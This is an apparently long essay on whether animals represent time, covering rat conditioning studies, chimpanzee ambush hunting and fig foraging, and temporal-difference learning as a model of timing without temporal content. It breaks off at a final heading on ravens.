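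*Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* describes a rat that first learns that cue B comes 4 seconds after cue A. On another day it learns that B comes 1 second after a reward. If the rat lines up the two sequences at B, the reward should fall 4 − 1 = 3 seconds after A. When experimenters then present A alone, rats respond as if they expect a reward, although A has never come with one.

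Matzel, Held and Miller did an early version in 1988 with electric shocks. As Leising, Sawa and Blaisdell (2007) describe it, the rats learned that A came before B, and later received shocks just before B. They showed little fear of B, which makes sense if they took B as a sign that the shock had already happened, but a lot of fear of A. An ordinary chain of associations, in which A reminds the rat of B and B reminds it of the shock, should have made A less frightening than B.

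An experiment by Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995) supports the same conclusion. Rats learned that tone A led to tone B, and separately that A led to a shock. The shock came as soon as A ended for one group and 5 seconds later for the other. Chandran and Thorwart explain in *Time in Associative Learning* (2021) that if the rats combined the two lessons into one sequence, the shock would coincide with B for the first group and come just after B for the second, so B would be a useful warning only for the second. The second group feared B more, even though a gap between a cue and a shock usually makes the cue less frightening.

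These experiments measured fear by how much a cue made the rats stop licking. Leising and colleagues objected that the strength of a reaction is only indirect evidence about when a rat expects something, so they used sugar water and recorded when rats put their noses into the feeder.

In the first phase, the rats heard a 60-second sound, during which a light flashed for 10 seconds. The light started 5 seconds into the sound for one group and 45 seconds into it for the other. In the second phase, both groups received sugar water for as long as the light was on. Finally, the rats heard the sound alone. Those that had seen the light early checked the feeder more between the 6th and 15th seconds than the others. Those that had seen it late tended to check more between the 46th and 55th seconds, but with 14 rats in each group this difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment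 with 20 rats per group again produced early and late peaks in checking, but not in rats whose sound had contained a different cue that never came with sugar water.

### Associations that include time

One of Hoerl and McCormack's two replies is that the rats never receive news out of order, because they learn each sequence in the order it happens. This seems right. Learning that a reward comes before B doesn't falsify anything the rat already knew about A and B, whereas Ann's news is misleading unless Carla knows that Ben moved the keys later. The experiments therefore don't show that rats escape the signature limit.

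The other reply is that associations are enough to explain the results if each one includes the timing of its two events. This works well for Leising's rats. The state of a rat's timer a few seconds into the sound could become linked to the light, and the light to sugar water. When the timer returned to that state, the rat would think of the light and then of the sugar water, at the right moment. It would not have to add or subtract anything, because the interval between the light and the sugar water was zero.

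The experiments in which the shock came before B are harder to explain this way. Suppose the rat has learned two routines, "after A, expect B" and "after the shock, expect B". Cue A triggers only the first, and neither would make the rat expect a shock. To fear A, the rat seems to need the information that the shock comes *before* B.

Alternatively, when B followed the shock in training, it may have reminded the rats of A, and A may then have become linked directly to the shock. Rats do sometimes learn this way. *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe* reports that after a few pairings of a sound and a light, rats linked the sound to a shock while they were learning to link the light to it. After many pairings, they connected the sound-light and light-shock memories only when they heard the sound again in the test.

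Molet, Miguez and colleagues, in *When Does Integration of Independently Acquired Temporal Relationships Take Place?*, tested when rats connect A to the shock in experiments like Miller's. After both phases of training, they presented the shared cue alone many times, which weakens what rats have learned about it. If the rats had already linked A directly to the shock, this should have had little effect on their fear of A. Chandran and Thorwart report that the fear became weak, so the rats seem to have kept what they learned in each phase separate and combined it during the test.

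A chain of simple associations would also break if the experimenters weakened its middle link. But explaining the fear of A by such a chain requires that being reminded of B frighten a rat more than actually hearing B. This is possible, since hearing B might also signal that the danger is over, but it is simpler to suppose that the rat remembers the order of B and the shock. Even if we call this memory an association, it still has temporal content, because the order it includes can be wrong.

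The case for subtraction is weaker. Miller's early experiments gave the rats intervals to combine but did not measure when they expected the shock, while Leising's measured timing but did not require the rats to do arithmetic. A better experiment would require subtraction and measure timing. Suppose B comes 40 seconds after A, and food comes 10 seconds before B for some rats and 30 seconds before B for others. When A comes alone, rats that subtract should check the feeder most often 30 seconds after A in the first group and 10 seconds after A in the second. A simple link between A and food would not produce that difference.

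### Sights and sounds that arrive at different times

Viera and Margolis (2019) argue in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time* that perception itself often has to deal with information that arrives in the wrong order. Sound travels much more slowly than light, so the noise of a hammer 34 metres away arrives about a tenth of a second after the sight of it. The eyes and ears also process signals at different speeds. To perceive events in the right order, the brain has to correct for these delays.

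Viera and Margolis's main example is a 2006 experiment by Stetson and colleagues. When people pressed a button and saw a flash about 35 milliseconds later, they perceived the flash as coming after the press. The experimenters then lengthened the delay to 135 milliseconds until people got used to it. When the delay returned to 35 milliseconds, people perceived the flash as coming *before* the press. The signals had the same timing both times, so the perceived order could not have depended only on the order in which they arrived. Viera and Margolis conclude that the perceptual system represents the order of events in the world, which temporal updating cannot do.

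They give four reasons to expect the same in animals:

- Animals' senses also work at different speeds, so animals face the same problem.
- Rats with damage to the hippocampus do badly with longer periods but still time very short ones well. Animals may therefore keep track of order over fractions of a second even if they can't think about the past.
- Rats, macaques and starlings perform much like people in tasks that test the perception of order.
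- Scientists' models of how people correct for delays draw largely on what they know about animal brains.

A correction can put signals in the right order without representing that order. Suppose the brain gets used to the longer delay and starts holding back its signal of the button press by 60 milliseconds. If a flash came 35 milliseconds after the press, its signal would then reach the next stage 25 milliseconds before the signal of the press. A television station does something similar when it delays the sound to match the picture. The next stage could overwrite its model with whatever arrives and usually be right, because an earlier stage had already corrected the order. The length of the delay would then be part of the signals' functional role.

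An adjustable delay can't explain everything about how people perceive order. *Causality influences children's and adults' experience of temporal order* (Tecwyn, Bechlivanidis and colleagues, 2020) discusses experiments in which adults tended to report events in the order that made causal sense instead of the order in which they happened. A mechanism that delayed every signal from one sense by the same amount wouldn't produce this effect. But everybody agrees that adults can represent order, so the result doesn't settle what animals do.

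Hoerl and McCormack reply to arguments from perception with the example of fighting fish, which in their view represent another fish but not a succession of flashes. Similarly, they say an animal can perceive movement by repeatedly replacing an object's old location with its new one. This reply is less convincing for animals that have learned to respond in one way when a sound comes before a light and in another when the light comes first. The fish's state could be about another fish, but it is hard to say what the state behind these learned responses is about if it is not about order. Hoerl and McCormack might answer that the animal perceives two different patterns, much as people can tell a rising whistle from a falling one without thinking about which note came first. That answer would be harder to defend if an animal that learned the order of two events in one task could use it in a different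 task.

Even if Viera and Margolis are right, their argument applies only to fractions of a second. They accept that perceiving order this way is not the same as being able to reason about moments in time. A rat could correct for the speed of sound and still be unable to handle information that arrives late about where someone moved its food.

### A search task for animals

The decisive experiment would be an animal version of the hairbrush task. Two keepers enter a room one after the other while a chimpanzee watches from outside. The chimpanzee can't see what they do there, but it knows from earlier games that the first keeper puts a banana in one of two boxes and the second moves it to the other. The door then opens to show each keeper standing behind the box she used, and the chimpanzee chooses a box. The keepers would have to switch who enters first from one animal to the next, so that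 the chimpanzees couldn't succeed by preferring one person.

The chimpanzee could still succeed by going to whichever keeper it saw enter last. A second game would rule this out. This time the shelf holds only one banana, and whoever enters first locks it in her box, so the right choice is the *first* keeper. A chimpanzee that chose correctly in both games, on its first attempt at each, would have used the order of two events to work out something it had not seen. With one attempt per animal, at least 10 of 12 chimpanzees would have to choose correctly in a game to make guessing an unlikely explanation.

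The test would also have to exclude physical signs of age. A dog may well come across a fresh trail before an older one and still follow the fresh one. It would then have learned about the events in the wrong order and acted correctly. But it could do this by following the stronger scent, without representing either trail as older.

Nobody appears to have published an animal version of the search task by December 2026. Viera and Margolis wrote in 2019 that the key animal studies of flexible order perception had not been done either. If chimpanzees passed both games, it would be very hard to argue that they only update a model of the present. If they failed, they might still represent order, like the four-year-olds, who could say which doll went first but could not find the brush.

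## Intercepting prey that is out of sight

Peacocke's example of an animal that has to represent time is an imaginary bird. Its prey comes out of a nest at regular intervals, and the bird knows where the prey started, which way it is going and how fast. To find prey it can no longer see, the bird has to combine this information with the time since the prey left the nest. If a vole left its hole 12 seconds ago and runs along a ditch at half a metre per second, it is now 6 metres from the hole.

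Peacocke calls the ability behind this representational preservation. It has three parts:

1. The animal represents the current state of the world (the vole is at its hole).
2. It represents a later state as it gains more information (the vole is 6 metres along the ditch).
3. It appreciates the interval between the two (12 seconds).

Under Morgan's Canon, we should prefer a simpler explanation if there is one, but Peacocke thinks there isn't one here. The amakihi only has to return after a delay, while a bird intercepting hidden prey has to go to a different position for each delay. In a passage that Kaufmann and Viera quote, Peacocke calls states with "durational contents" an "essential component" of the explanation of where the bird takes its prey to be.

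Liu describes the third part differently, as combining representations from different moments to keep track of the same object or event. Another of Peacocke's examples, which Liu discusses, fits this wording better. Someone finds their pocket empty, remembers where they last used their wallet, and goes back there to look. This person relates an earlier state of the world to the present one, but doesn't need to know whether one hour has passed or three. The bird's success depends on the length of the interval, so the bird example is the better test of whether an animal represents durations.

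### A table in place of a calculation

Kaufmann and Viera think that even the behaviour of Peacocke's bird has a deflationary explanation. The bird could learn rules of the form "when the inner process is in this state, fly this far". Suppose the sight of a vole leaving its hole starts a process in the bird's brain, which reaches states A, B, C and D at four-second intervals. If voles always run at 0.5 metres per second, the bird can learn the right distance for each state by trial and error, but those distances would be wrong for a faster vole.

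| State of the process | Time since the vole left | Distance learned at 0.5 m/s | True distance at 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | 2 m | 3 m |
| B | 8 seconds | 4 m | 6 m |
| C | 12 seconds | 6 m | 9 m |
| D | 16 seconds | 8 m | 12 m |

In state C, the bird lands 3 metres short. It needs a second column of distances to catch the faster voles and another column for each additional speed, so four states and ten speeds require 40 entries. A bird that multiplies speed by time needs no stored distances and would find a vole running at a new speed on the first attempt.

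A bird that relied on a table could still succeed at a new speed. If it had learned columns for 0.5 and 1 metre per second, it could handle 0.75 metres per second in state C by averaging the entries of 6 and 12 metres and flying to 9, the correct distance. Speeds well outside the practised range would be a harder test. If the bird could scale its whole column in proportion to any speed, each entry would in effect serve as a measure of elapsed time, and the bird would be using the table to multiply.

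But the bird may need neither a table nor a multiplication. A child who sees a cat walk behind a wall can keep pointing at it by sliding a finger along the top of the wall at the cat's speed. This works however fast the cat walks, and the child doesn't have to count seconds. The bird could likewise have a state that marks the vole's position on its map of the surroundings and moves at the vole's speed. It would be adding up small steps of distance instead of multiplying the speed by a total time. This is temporal updating in Hoerl and McCormack's sense, since the bird keeps only the vole's present position and overwrites it as the vole moves. So Peacocke is wrong that finding the prey requires a state about a duration, even when the prey's speed is new to the bird.

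Catching the prey is harder than finding it. The finger shows where the cat is now, but the bird must aim for where the vole will be when the bird arrives. If the flight takes 3 seconds and the vole runs at 0.75 metres per second, the bird has to aim 2.25 metres ahead of it. The bird could learn to aim further ahead for faster voles and longer flights, but it would again need either a calculation or a table, this time with both speeds and flight times.

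### What a clock adds

Kaufmann and Viera treat the bird as another case of well-timed behaviour that has a deflationary explanation. They think such an explanation is always available, so they look for the best explanation of what an animal does rather than the only possible one.

The evidence they look for is the varied use that people make of a bucket as a clock. They divide it into three markers:

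- Systematic use means reading the levels in between, such as half a bucket.
- Flexible use means timing different things. Kaufmann and Viera distinguish flexibility within a task, when the clock helps to coordinate various actions towards one goal, from flexibility across tasks with different goals.
- Informational transfer means combining the reading with other information, such as a speed.

An animal might represent time without showing all three. Kaufmann and Viera don't start from a theory of what gives a state its content, because any such theory would be as controversial as the conclusion.

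Informational transfer is hard to distinguish from simpler processes. The child's sliding finger is in the right place at every moment and at every speed, so the child appears to have multiplied a speed by a time. An animal that used a duration before it had elapsed would provide clearer evidence of informational transfer, because a process running in real time would not yet have reached the answer.

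### Ambushes in the Taï forest

Kaufmann and Viera find all three markers in the wild chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire. These chimpanzees hunt red colobus monkeys, which live 40 to 50 metres up and can sit on branches too thin to hold a chimpanzee. In *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees*, Boesch (2002) describes four roles in the hunt. A driver keeps the monkeys moving in one direction, blockers climb trees to close off escape routes, and a chaser tries to catch a monkey by speed. An ambusher runs ahead on the ground, mostly out of the monkeys' sight, and climbs a tree they have not yet reached.

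Boesch grades how much a hunter anticipates. In a half anticipation, the hunter predicts the monkeys' direction but waits at the foot of a tree until a monkey arrives. In a full anticipation, he also allows for their speed and climbs before any monkey enters the tree. In a double anticipation, he allows for how another hunter's next move will change the monkeys' route.

Kaufmann and Viera give three figures for these hunts, but none quite matches Boesch's fieldwork or the earlier study by Boesch and Boesch, *Hunting Behavior of Wild Chimpanzees in the Tai National Park* (1989).

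| Kaufmann and Viera | Field studies |
|---|---|
| 77% of hunts are group hunts | 84% were group hunts (274 of 326). In 77% of those (211), the hunters took different, complementary roles |
| Hunts last 16 minutes on average | 82 hunts lasted about 18 minutes on average. The search for prey beforehand took 16 minutes 27 seconds |
| 32% of 262 hunts involved full or double anticipation | 32% of 262 anticipatory movements were full anticipations |

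The first discrepancy doesn't affect the argument and is easy to explain, since Boesch also describes the 77 per cent as a share of all hunts. The third matters more because a hunter anticipated the monkeys in all 262 movements, so we can't work out from the 32 per cent how many hunts included a full anticipation. The figure does show that in most of these movements the hunter predicted where the monkeys would go but not when they would get there. Double anticipations were rarer still. Boesch reports seeing only eight, five of them by a male called Brutus, although a table of meat shares in the same paper lists 17.

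An ambusher has to time only the part of the hunt between losing sight of the monkeys and their arrival at his tree. In an 18-minute hunt, that could be several minutes or well under one. Kaufmann and Viera place his timing at the scale of several minutes. They need that scale to count it as cognition, because perceptual memory lasts a few seconds at most.

They argue that an ambusher can't have linked a fixed starting situation to a fixed action, because the number of hunters, the positions of the blockers and the layout of the forest all vary from hunt to hunt. He has to start at the right moment in new situations, move quickly in one hunt and slowly in another, and combine the monkeys' position and speed with time to work out where to intercept them.

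People catch a ball without estimating its path or how long it will take to come down. They move so as to keep it at a fixed place in view, which brings them to it. Kaufmann and Viera reply that this method needs constant sensory contact with the target, which an ambusher doesn't have. Boesch's observations partly support them. Younger hunters looked at the monkeys constantly, while older males looked less often and chose trees far ahead.

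But an ambusher who can't see the monkeys may still hear them. Visibility on the forest floor is 20 metres at most, and Boesch and Boesch had the impression that chimpanzees detect their prey mostly by ear, from sounds such as leaves rustling as monkeys jump. A male on the ground might track the noise overhead and stay ahead of it. This would give him the sensory contact that Kaufmann and Viera say is missing, though he wouldn't be using the catcher's method.

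The hunter also only has to be early, not exactly on time. A male who climbs a minute before the monkeys arrive makes a full anticipation, just as one who climbs five seconds before does. As Boesch describes the task, the hunter must convert the prey's speed into a distance to run ahead. This could be a learned link between a speed and a distance that includes no duration, like an entry in the bird's table.

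Boesch adds that the hunter must judge how long the climb will take. If the monkeys move at 1 metre per second and the climb takes 40 seconds, he needs a lead of at least 40 metres. If a taller tree takes 60 seconds to climb, he needs at least 60 metres. A chimpanzee that allowed the right lead for new combinations of speed and height would be easier to explain with a calculation than with a table. But a generous lead works for most combinations, and Boesch's three grades don't record how much lead each hunter allowed.

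Ambushers have plenty of time to learn rules of thumb. Males start hunting monkeys at about ten, and only those over 30 routinely made full anticipations. In the 248 hunts that Boesch analysed by role, the average male made 108 hunting movements. As Kaufmann and Viera point out, these can't have covered every arrangement of trees and hunters. But over 20 years of broadly similar hunts, a male could learn to stay a certain number of trees ahead of the noise, and further ahead when the monkeys are moving fast.

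Boesch judged only four of the 262 anticipations to be mistakes, in which the hunter picked a tree that the monkeys could not reach or did not come to. But failed anticipations are harder for an observer to recognise than successful ones, because a male who climbs a tree that no monkey comes near may not look as if he was anticipating anything.

It is also somewhat unclear how much an ambusher has to predict. Albiach-Serrano (2024), in *Hunting roles in chimpanzees?*, asks whether these hunts follow a joint strategy or result from individual decisions. If each male just heads for the best gap that the others have left, the one who ends up in the right tree may have predicted less than the word "ambusher" implies.

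I think the hunts are better evidence that chimpanzees represent the future than that they measure durations. A male who climbs an empty tree and hides there seems to expect monkeys to arrive, but he could expect this without estimating how long they will take. It is also possible that he expects nothing and only represents the tree as a good place to catch monkeys.

### Leaving early for figs

The chimpanzees' breakfasts provide a different kind of evidence, because the animals seem to choose when to set off. Janmaat (2019) explains in *What animals do not do or fail to find* that figs don't last long on the tree, and that more animal species eat them than eat any other genus of plant. A chimpanzee that sleeps far from a fig tree and sets off at the usual hour may find it stripped. Janmaat therefore predicted that chimpanzees would leave their nests earlier for distant figs.

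She and her colleagues followed five female chimpanzees for 275 days in three periods when food was scarce. The females left earlier for figs than for other fruit, especially when the fig trees were far away, and they reached distant fig trees at about the same time as near ones. According to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*, the females set off before sunrise on a fifth of the mornings when they ate figs for breakfast, and the researchers took the weather into account. Kaufmann and Viera report that the chimpanzees put off dangerous journeys along the forest floor for less contested fruit, sometimes until two hours after sunrise.

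Kaufmann and Viera argue that these female chimpanzees worked out when to leave based on the distance, the type of journey and when they needed to arrive. Some of the trees were 900 metres away, too far to see or smell from the nest. The chimpanzees are almost entirely nomadic, so they could not have learned a separate departure time for every combination of nest and tree.

The female chimpanzees placed their nests more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when it was figs or other short-lived fruit, although Kaufmann and Viera say that knowledge of fruit trees did not influence where the chimpanzees slept. Kaufmann and Viera also say that departure times varied by several hours depending on the location of the fruit. Distance alone can't account for that, because a chimpanzee walking at 3 kilometres an hour covers 900 metres in 18 minutes. Most of the difference would have to come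 from something else, such as the kind of fruit or the danger of walking in the dark.

A female could also leave earlier for distant figs without calculating anything. At 3 kilometres an hour, if she needs to arrive at 6:40, she should leave at 6:36 for a tree 200 metres away and at 6:24 for one 800 metres away. She might work this out from the length of the journey, or she might have learned to set off in dimmer light when the figs are further away, after arriving late from distant nests and finding the fruit gone. This rule depends only on distance, so it works from nests she has never used. She would also adjust it after late arrivals until she reached far and near trees at similar times, which is the pattern Janmaat found.

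A change in the journey would be more informative than a change in the nest. Suppose a storm brings down trees across a familiar route, doubling the travel time, and a female sees the damage in the evening. If she left earlier the next morning, before she had ever been late by that route, she would have taken account of travel time and not just distance. If she left at the usual hour and adjusted only after missing the figs, the learned rule would be enough to explain her behavior.

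Janmaat knows that field data leave room for such alternatives. She quotes the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's view that researchers can almost never identify the processes behind a behaviour without experiments, but replies that observers can exclude many rival explanations if they think of them in advance. She used 46 field studies of when primates leave their sleeping sites to choose what to control for in her analysis of departure times.

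One of her methods would help here. When her team studied how chimpanzees look for fruit, they focused on the trees that the animals inspected and found empty, which made up 38 per cent of all trees inspected. An empty tree has no fruit to see or smell, so only the chimpanzees' expectations could have made them look up. Similarly, if chimpanzees set out early for a distant fig tree that other animals had stripped overnight, they could not be responding to the smell of figs.

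The breakfasts and the hunts may also depend on different clocks. Kaufmann and Viera suggest that the females use either their daily clock or an interval timed from a fixed point in the day, such as sunrise. A female who leaves before dawn can't be timing from that morning's sunrise, so the daily clock is more likely on those days. An ambusher needs a mechanism that works over minutes. Kaufmann and Viera accept that the two cases would show flexibility across tasks only if the same mechanism served both. So far, they have evidence of flexibility within each task.

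### When the explanations converge

Kaufmann and Viera grant that a deflationist could add assumptions until the two explanations differed only in wording. The deflationist could suppose, for instance, that a chimpanzee's associations extend to intermediate states, new situations and combinations with speed. But Kaufmann and Viera object that a simple theory of association gives us no reason to expect this, whereas we would expect it if the animal had a clock.

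I doubt that the comparison favours clocks as clearly as this suggests. A person can read a watch without knowing how to work out a distance from a time and a speed. The explanation that attributes temporal content therefore also needs an extra assumption, that chimpanzees can combine a time and a speed in this way. Kaufmann and Viera would say that the hunts support this assumption, but they do so only if a learned lead can't explain them.

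The dispute is partly about substance, because experiments can tell a clock from the deflationary alternatives. A deflationary model would differ from a clock in name alone only if it did everything a clock does. The bird's table fails when the prey's speed is far outside the table's range, and the sliding finger can't give an answer in advance.

For example, a chimpanzee could learn in one game that a hatch opens 5 seconds after a red lamp comes on and 15 seconds after a blue one. In another game, without lamps, it could watch carts carry food through a covered tunnel at 0.2 or 0.4 metres per second. In the test, a lamp comes on as a cart enters the tunnel. The chimpanzee must immediately choose one of several hatches along the side, all of which will open briefly after the delay it learned for that lamp.

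| Speed of cart | Red lamp (5 seconds) | Blue lamp (15 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | Hatch at 1 m | Hatch at 3 m |
| 0.4 m/s | Hatch at 2 m | Hatch at 6 m |

The chimpanzee would have no learned entry for any of these combinations, and it would have to choose before a sliding finger could reach the answer. If it chose correctly on its first attempt at each, it must have known from the lamp how long the cart would travel, in a form it could combine with a speed. A preference for further hatches with faster carts and with the blue lamp would not show this, because a chimpanzee could follow the rules "faster means further" and "blue means further" without any measure of time.

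### Other apes and other animals

Kaufmann and Viera expect to find the same abilities in other apes. Skywalker gibbons, which often forage far from where they sleep, travel faster on the way back when they have further to go before sunset. They also leave earlier in the morning for distant, short-lived fruit. In Sumatra, a dominant male orangutan's long calls indicate which way he will travel, and his night calls indicate his direction the next morning. Some data suggest that females stay near these males by intercepting their paths over several hours. Kaufmann and Viera acknowledge that none of this evidence is detailed enough to show temporal cognition. Their case for apes in general rests on similar ways of life and close evolutionary relationships.

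In *Temporal Cognition in Animals*, Kaufmann (2026) defends the much broader claim that temporal cognition is widespread in nature, using comparisons that include marine mammals, birds and insects. By the standard she and Viera apply to chimpanzees, this claim requires evidence that each kind of animal uses its timing in varied ways. Honeybees are a promising case because they rely on the time of day both to visit food at the right hour and to steer by the sun. If one clock serves both purposes, bees have some of the flexibility across tasks that nobody has yet shown in the Taï chimpanzees.

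## Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a method by which a program learns from experience which situations lead to reward. The program can learn to trade the size of a reward against the wait for it, and we can inspect every step it takes and search everything it stores for a state that represents time. We can't see how a chimpanzee or a jay decides when to act, so arguments about those animals depend on what their behaviour requires.

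### States, rewards and values

Temporal-difference learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent, which may be a program, a robot or a model of an animal, moves through a series of states. *Uncovering the ‘state’* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) describes a state as an internal representation that summarises whatever in the agent and its surroundings matters for future behaviour on a task. One example could be "at the fork in the path". At each step, the agent moves from a state *s* to a next state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, a number that is often zero.

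The agent's goal is a large discounted return. If the next rewards are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the return is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes a step after that. The value of a state, written V(*s*), is the agent's estimate of the average return from that state onwards.

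The agent could learn V(*s*) by waiting until all the rewards had arrived and adding them up. Temporal-difference learning uses a shortcut. The return from *s* is the next reward plus γ times the return from *s′*, and the agent already has an estimate of the return from *s′*. So after each step it makes this update:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

The target is *r* + γV(*s′*), and the expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which measures how far the old estimate was from the target. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves toward the target, so with α = 0.5 it moves halfway.

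### Three passes along a chain

Suppose an agent always goes from A to B to C, and then receives a reward of 1 as it leaves C and the trial ends. All the values start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many passes | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

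On the first pass, only V(C) changes, because the agent gets no reward on the other steps and expects none. On the second pass, the agent moves from B to C, which now has a value of 0.5. The target for B is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and V(B) moves halfway there. The reward first affects V(A) on the third pass. The values stop changing when every prediction error is zero, which happens when V(A) = 0.81, V(B) = 0.9 and V(C) = 1.

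A ends up with a lower value than C because the reward is two steps further from A. The agent produces this difference by multiplying by 0.9 at each of two updates, without counting steps, and it stores only a single number for each state.

### Eligibility traces

In a long chain, value takes many passes to spread back to the start. Programmers often speed this up with eligibility traces. Each state has a trace, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ on every step, where λ is another number between 0 and 1 that the programmer chooses. After a prediction error, the agent updates each state's value in proportion to that state's trace.

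With λ = 0.8, each trace is multiplied by 0.72 at every step. When the agent first leaves C and gets the reward, the traces of C, B and A are 1, 0.72 and 0.52. The first pass then gives the three states values of 0.5, 0.36 and 0.26, so the agent has learned something about all of them at once.

A trace is a timing process, and it comes close to a readout because the agent multiplies it by an error. If the agent has visited a state only once, the trace also gives the exact time since that visit. But a state that the agent occupied both one and two steps ago has a trace of 0.72 + 0.52 = 1.24, which is higher than the trace of a state it has just entered for the first time. This would be an error in a record of how recently the agent was there, but it makes sense as a share of the credit for a reward. Some programmers reset the trace to 1 at each visit, which makes it correspond to the time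 since the last visit. Even then, the trace only determines how much a value changes, and its decay is part of that functional role, so we need not treat it as representing a duration.

### A choice between delays

The agent now faces a choice between two paths. One brings a reward of 0.6 on the first step. The other brings nothing for four steps and a reward of 1 on the fifth. After enough practice, the agent values the short path at 0.6 and the long one at 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so it takes the long one. If the larger reward comes on the sixth step instead, the long path is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the agent takes the short one.

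At the fork, the system only compares two numbers, and it stores no delay anywhere. Yet one extra step of delay has changed its choice, as if it had weighed the wait against the size of the reward.

The length of a step affects how much the agent discounts a delayed reward. Suppose each step lasts one second, and someone then speeds up the agent's processing so that a step takes half a second. The rewards still arrive after the same number of seconds, and γ is still 0.9 per step, so the agent now discounts each reward over twice as many steps.

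| Reward | Value with one-second steps | Value with half-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 after 1 second | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 1 after 5 seconds | 0.656 | 0.387 |

The agent now prefers the smaller reward. The rewards and their delays in seconds are unchanged, but the larger reward is now ten steps away instead of five and loses a tenth of its value at each step after the first. An engineer could restore the old preference by increasing γ from 0.9 to its square root, about 0.949.

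The agent's timing therefore depended on the fixed schedule of updates. The pace of the steps and the discount factor together determine how much value falls per second. Changing the pace doesn't make the agent wrong about the number of seconds, because nothing in it referred to seconds before the change.

### Brown's argument

Brown analyses reinforcement learning algorithms to argue that an agent could be rational across time without representing time, if two common ideas are right. The first, from influential accounts of temporal representation, is that the term applies only to mental representations with explicit temporal contents, such as durations and relations of before and after, and not to mere sensitivity to time. The second is that being rational across time means maximising total expected discounted utility.

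The chain and the fork suggest how to build such an argument:

1. Some temporal-difference methods learn the choices that bring the greatest expected discounted return. This holds if there are finitely many states, each state includes everything that bears on what comes next, and the agent tries every action often enough while its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.
2. Such an agent stores a value for each action in each state. The programmer fixes the discount factor and the other settings in advance.
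3. None of these numbers has to represent a duration or an order. Delays affect the agent's choices because value shrinks at every step.
4. So, on the common view of rationality, the agent is rational across time without any state about time.

The agent is also consistent in a way that economists often treat as a mark of rationality. Adding ten steps before the fork shrinks the values of the two paths to 0.209 and 0.229. Both shrink by the same factor, so an agent that prefers the larger reward from far away still prefers it when the smaller one is within reach. People and animals often switch to the smaller reward at that point. An agent with a fixed discount factor avoids this switch without thinking about the future.

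Brown's claim is about what is possible and does not imply that any real animal works this way. People who find the conclusion absurd can avoid it by giving up one of the two ideas, requiring either more for rationality or less for temporal representation. Kaufmann and Viera credit Brown with a point much like their own, that we can always describe a timing process without attributing temporal content to it. Brown (2020) nevertheless argues in *Animal Minds in Time* that an animal's ways of representing time, along with the nature of its memory, are crucial to the rest of its capacities.

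### Is "reward to come" about time?

An opponent can object that value has temporal content by definition, because it is an estimate of reward *to come* and the formula for the return includes the order and delay of every future reward. If a state has temporal content whenever its accuracy conditions involve time, V(A) = 0.81 seems to have temporal content.

A bond's price, for example, depends on the dates of its payments, and an analyst has to look at those dates to check whether the price is right. But the price is only an amount of money, so a trader with a list of correct prices can pick the most valuable bond without knowing when any of them pays out.

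Value hides delays in the same way. If the reward at the end of the chain moves two steps further away, the correct value of A falls from 0.81 to 0.656. It falls by the same amount if the reward stays where it was but shrinks from 1 to 0.81. The agent's old estimate is equally too high in both cases, and nothing in the number makes it a mistake about delay in the first case and about reward size in the second.

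Researchers at Indiana University see this as a limitation of common reinforcement learning methods, since a small reward soon and a large one much later can look alike once an agent reduces each to one number. They are developing models that replace the number with a timeline of expected rewards, detailed for the near future and vaguer further ahead. If the agent at the fork suddenly had only three steps left before its battery died, it could use a timeline to predict that the larger reward would come too late, and take the 0.6 instead. An agent with only values would set off down the long path and get nothing. The timeline can be wrong about when a reward will come, so it has temporal content that a value lacks.

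We can read a state's value as a property of the present situation, namely how good it is to be there. It may also represent that reward lies ahead, even if it doesn't specify when. But values are more like fragility than like predictions. A vase is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it, although its fragility concerns what would happen if somebody did. Similarly, if a state brings a reward of 1 on half of all visits and nothing on the rest, its correct value is 0.5, and the agent was not mistaken about the state on the visits that brought nothing.

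The definition of value in terms of later rewards still explains why the agent's estimates settle where they do. It therefore addresses what Hoerl and McCormack call the sensitivity question, which is how the agent's states come to match the world. To explain a particular choice, we only need to know which estimate is higher. Value might still have content about the future on a theory like Viera's, which is based on what a state has the function of carrying information about. That would not undermine Brown's argument, because it concerns accounts that require explicit contents such as durations and before-and-after relations.

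### Which state came first

The update rule does have a direction, since it changes the value of the earlier state based on the later one. If a programmer swapped the two, the empty room that the agent enters after its reward would gain all the value, and A, B and C would stay at zero.

Hayman and Huebner (2019) think that this kind of learning poses a problem for Hoerl and McCormack. In *Temporal updating, behavioral learning, and the phenomenology of time-consciousness*, they draw on recent work in reinforcement learning to argue that temporal updating needs at least some temporal structure, and so cannot represent the world only as present. They connect this with experience, arguing that if we experienced a moving ball only as present, each momentary state would contain a ball at rest, and nothing would join these states into an experience of movement.

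Hoerl and McCormack reply that they never meant to limit perceptual experience to snapshots, and that overwriting an object's old position with its new one is enough for perceiving movement.

However, a temporal-difference learner that overwrote everything could not learn. When it arrives at C, it has to keep B for one more step to update B's value. As with Gross's creature that sees red and opens a pore shortly afterwards, we can choose whether to describe what is stored as "B" or "B, a moment ago". "B" is enough, because the delay is always one step and the agent never has to work out how long ago it was in B. It only needs a rule that always updates the stored state's value.

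Eligibility traces complicate this because the agent keeps many earlier states at once, at different strengths. But it still doesn't use the strengths to work out which state came first. Hayman and Huebner are therefore right that the process needs a temporal structure, if that means earlier and later states play different parts in it. Whether anything represents that structure is a separate question, and the update rule doesn't require it to be represented.

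### Ravens that wait

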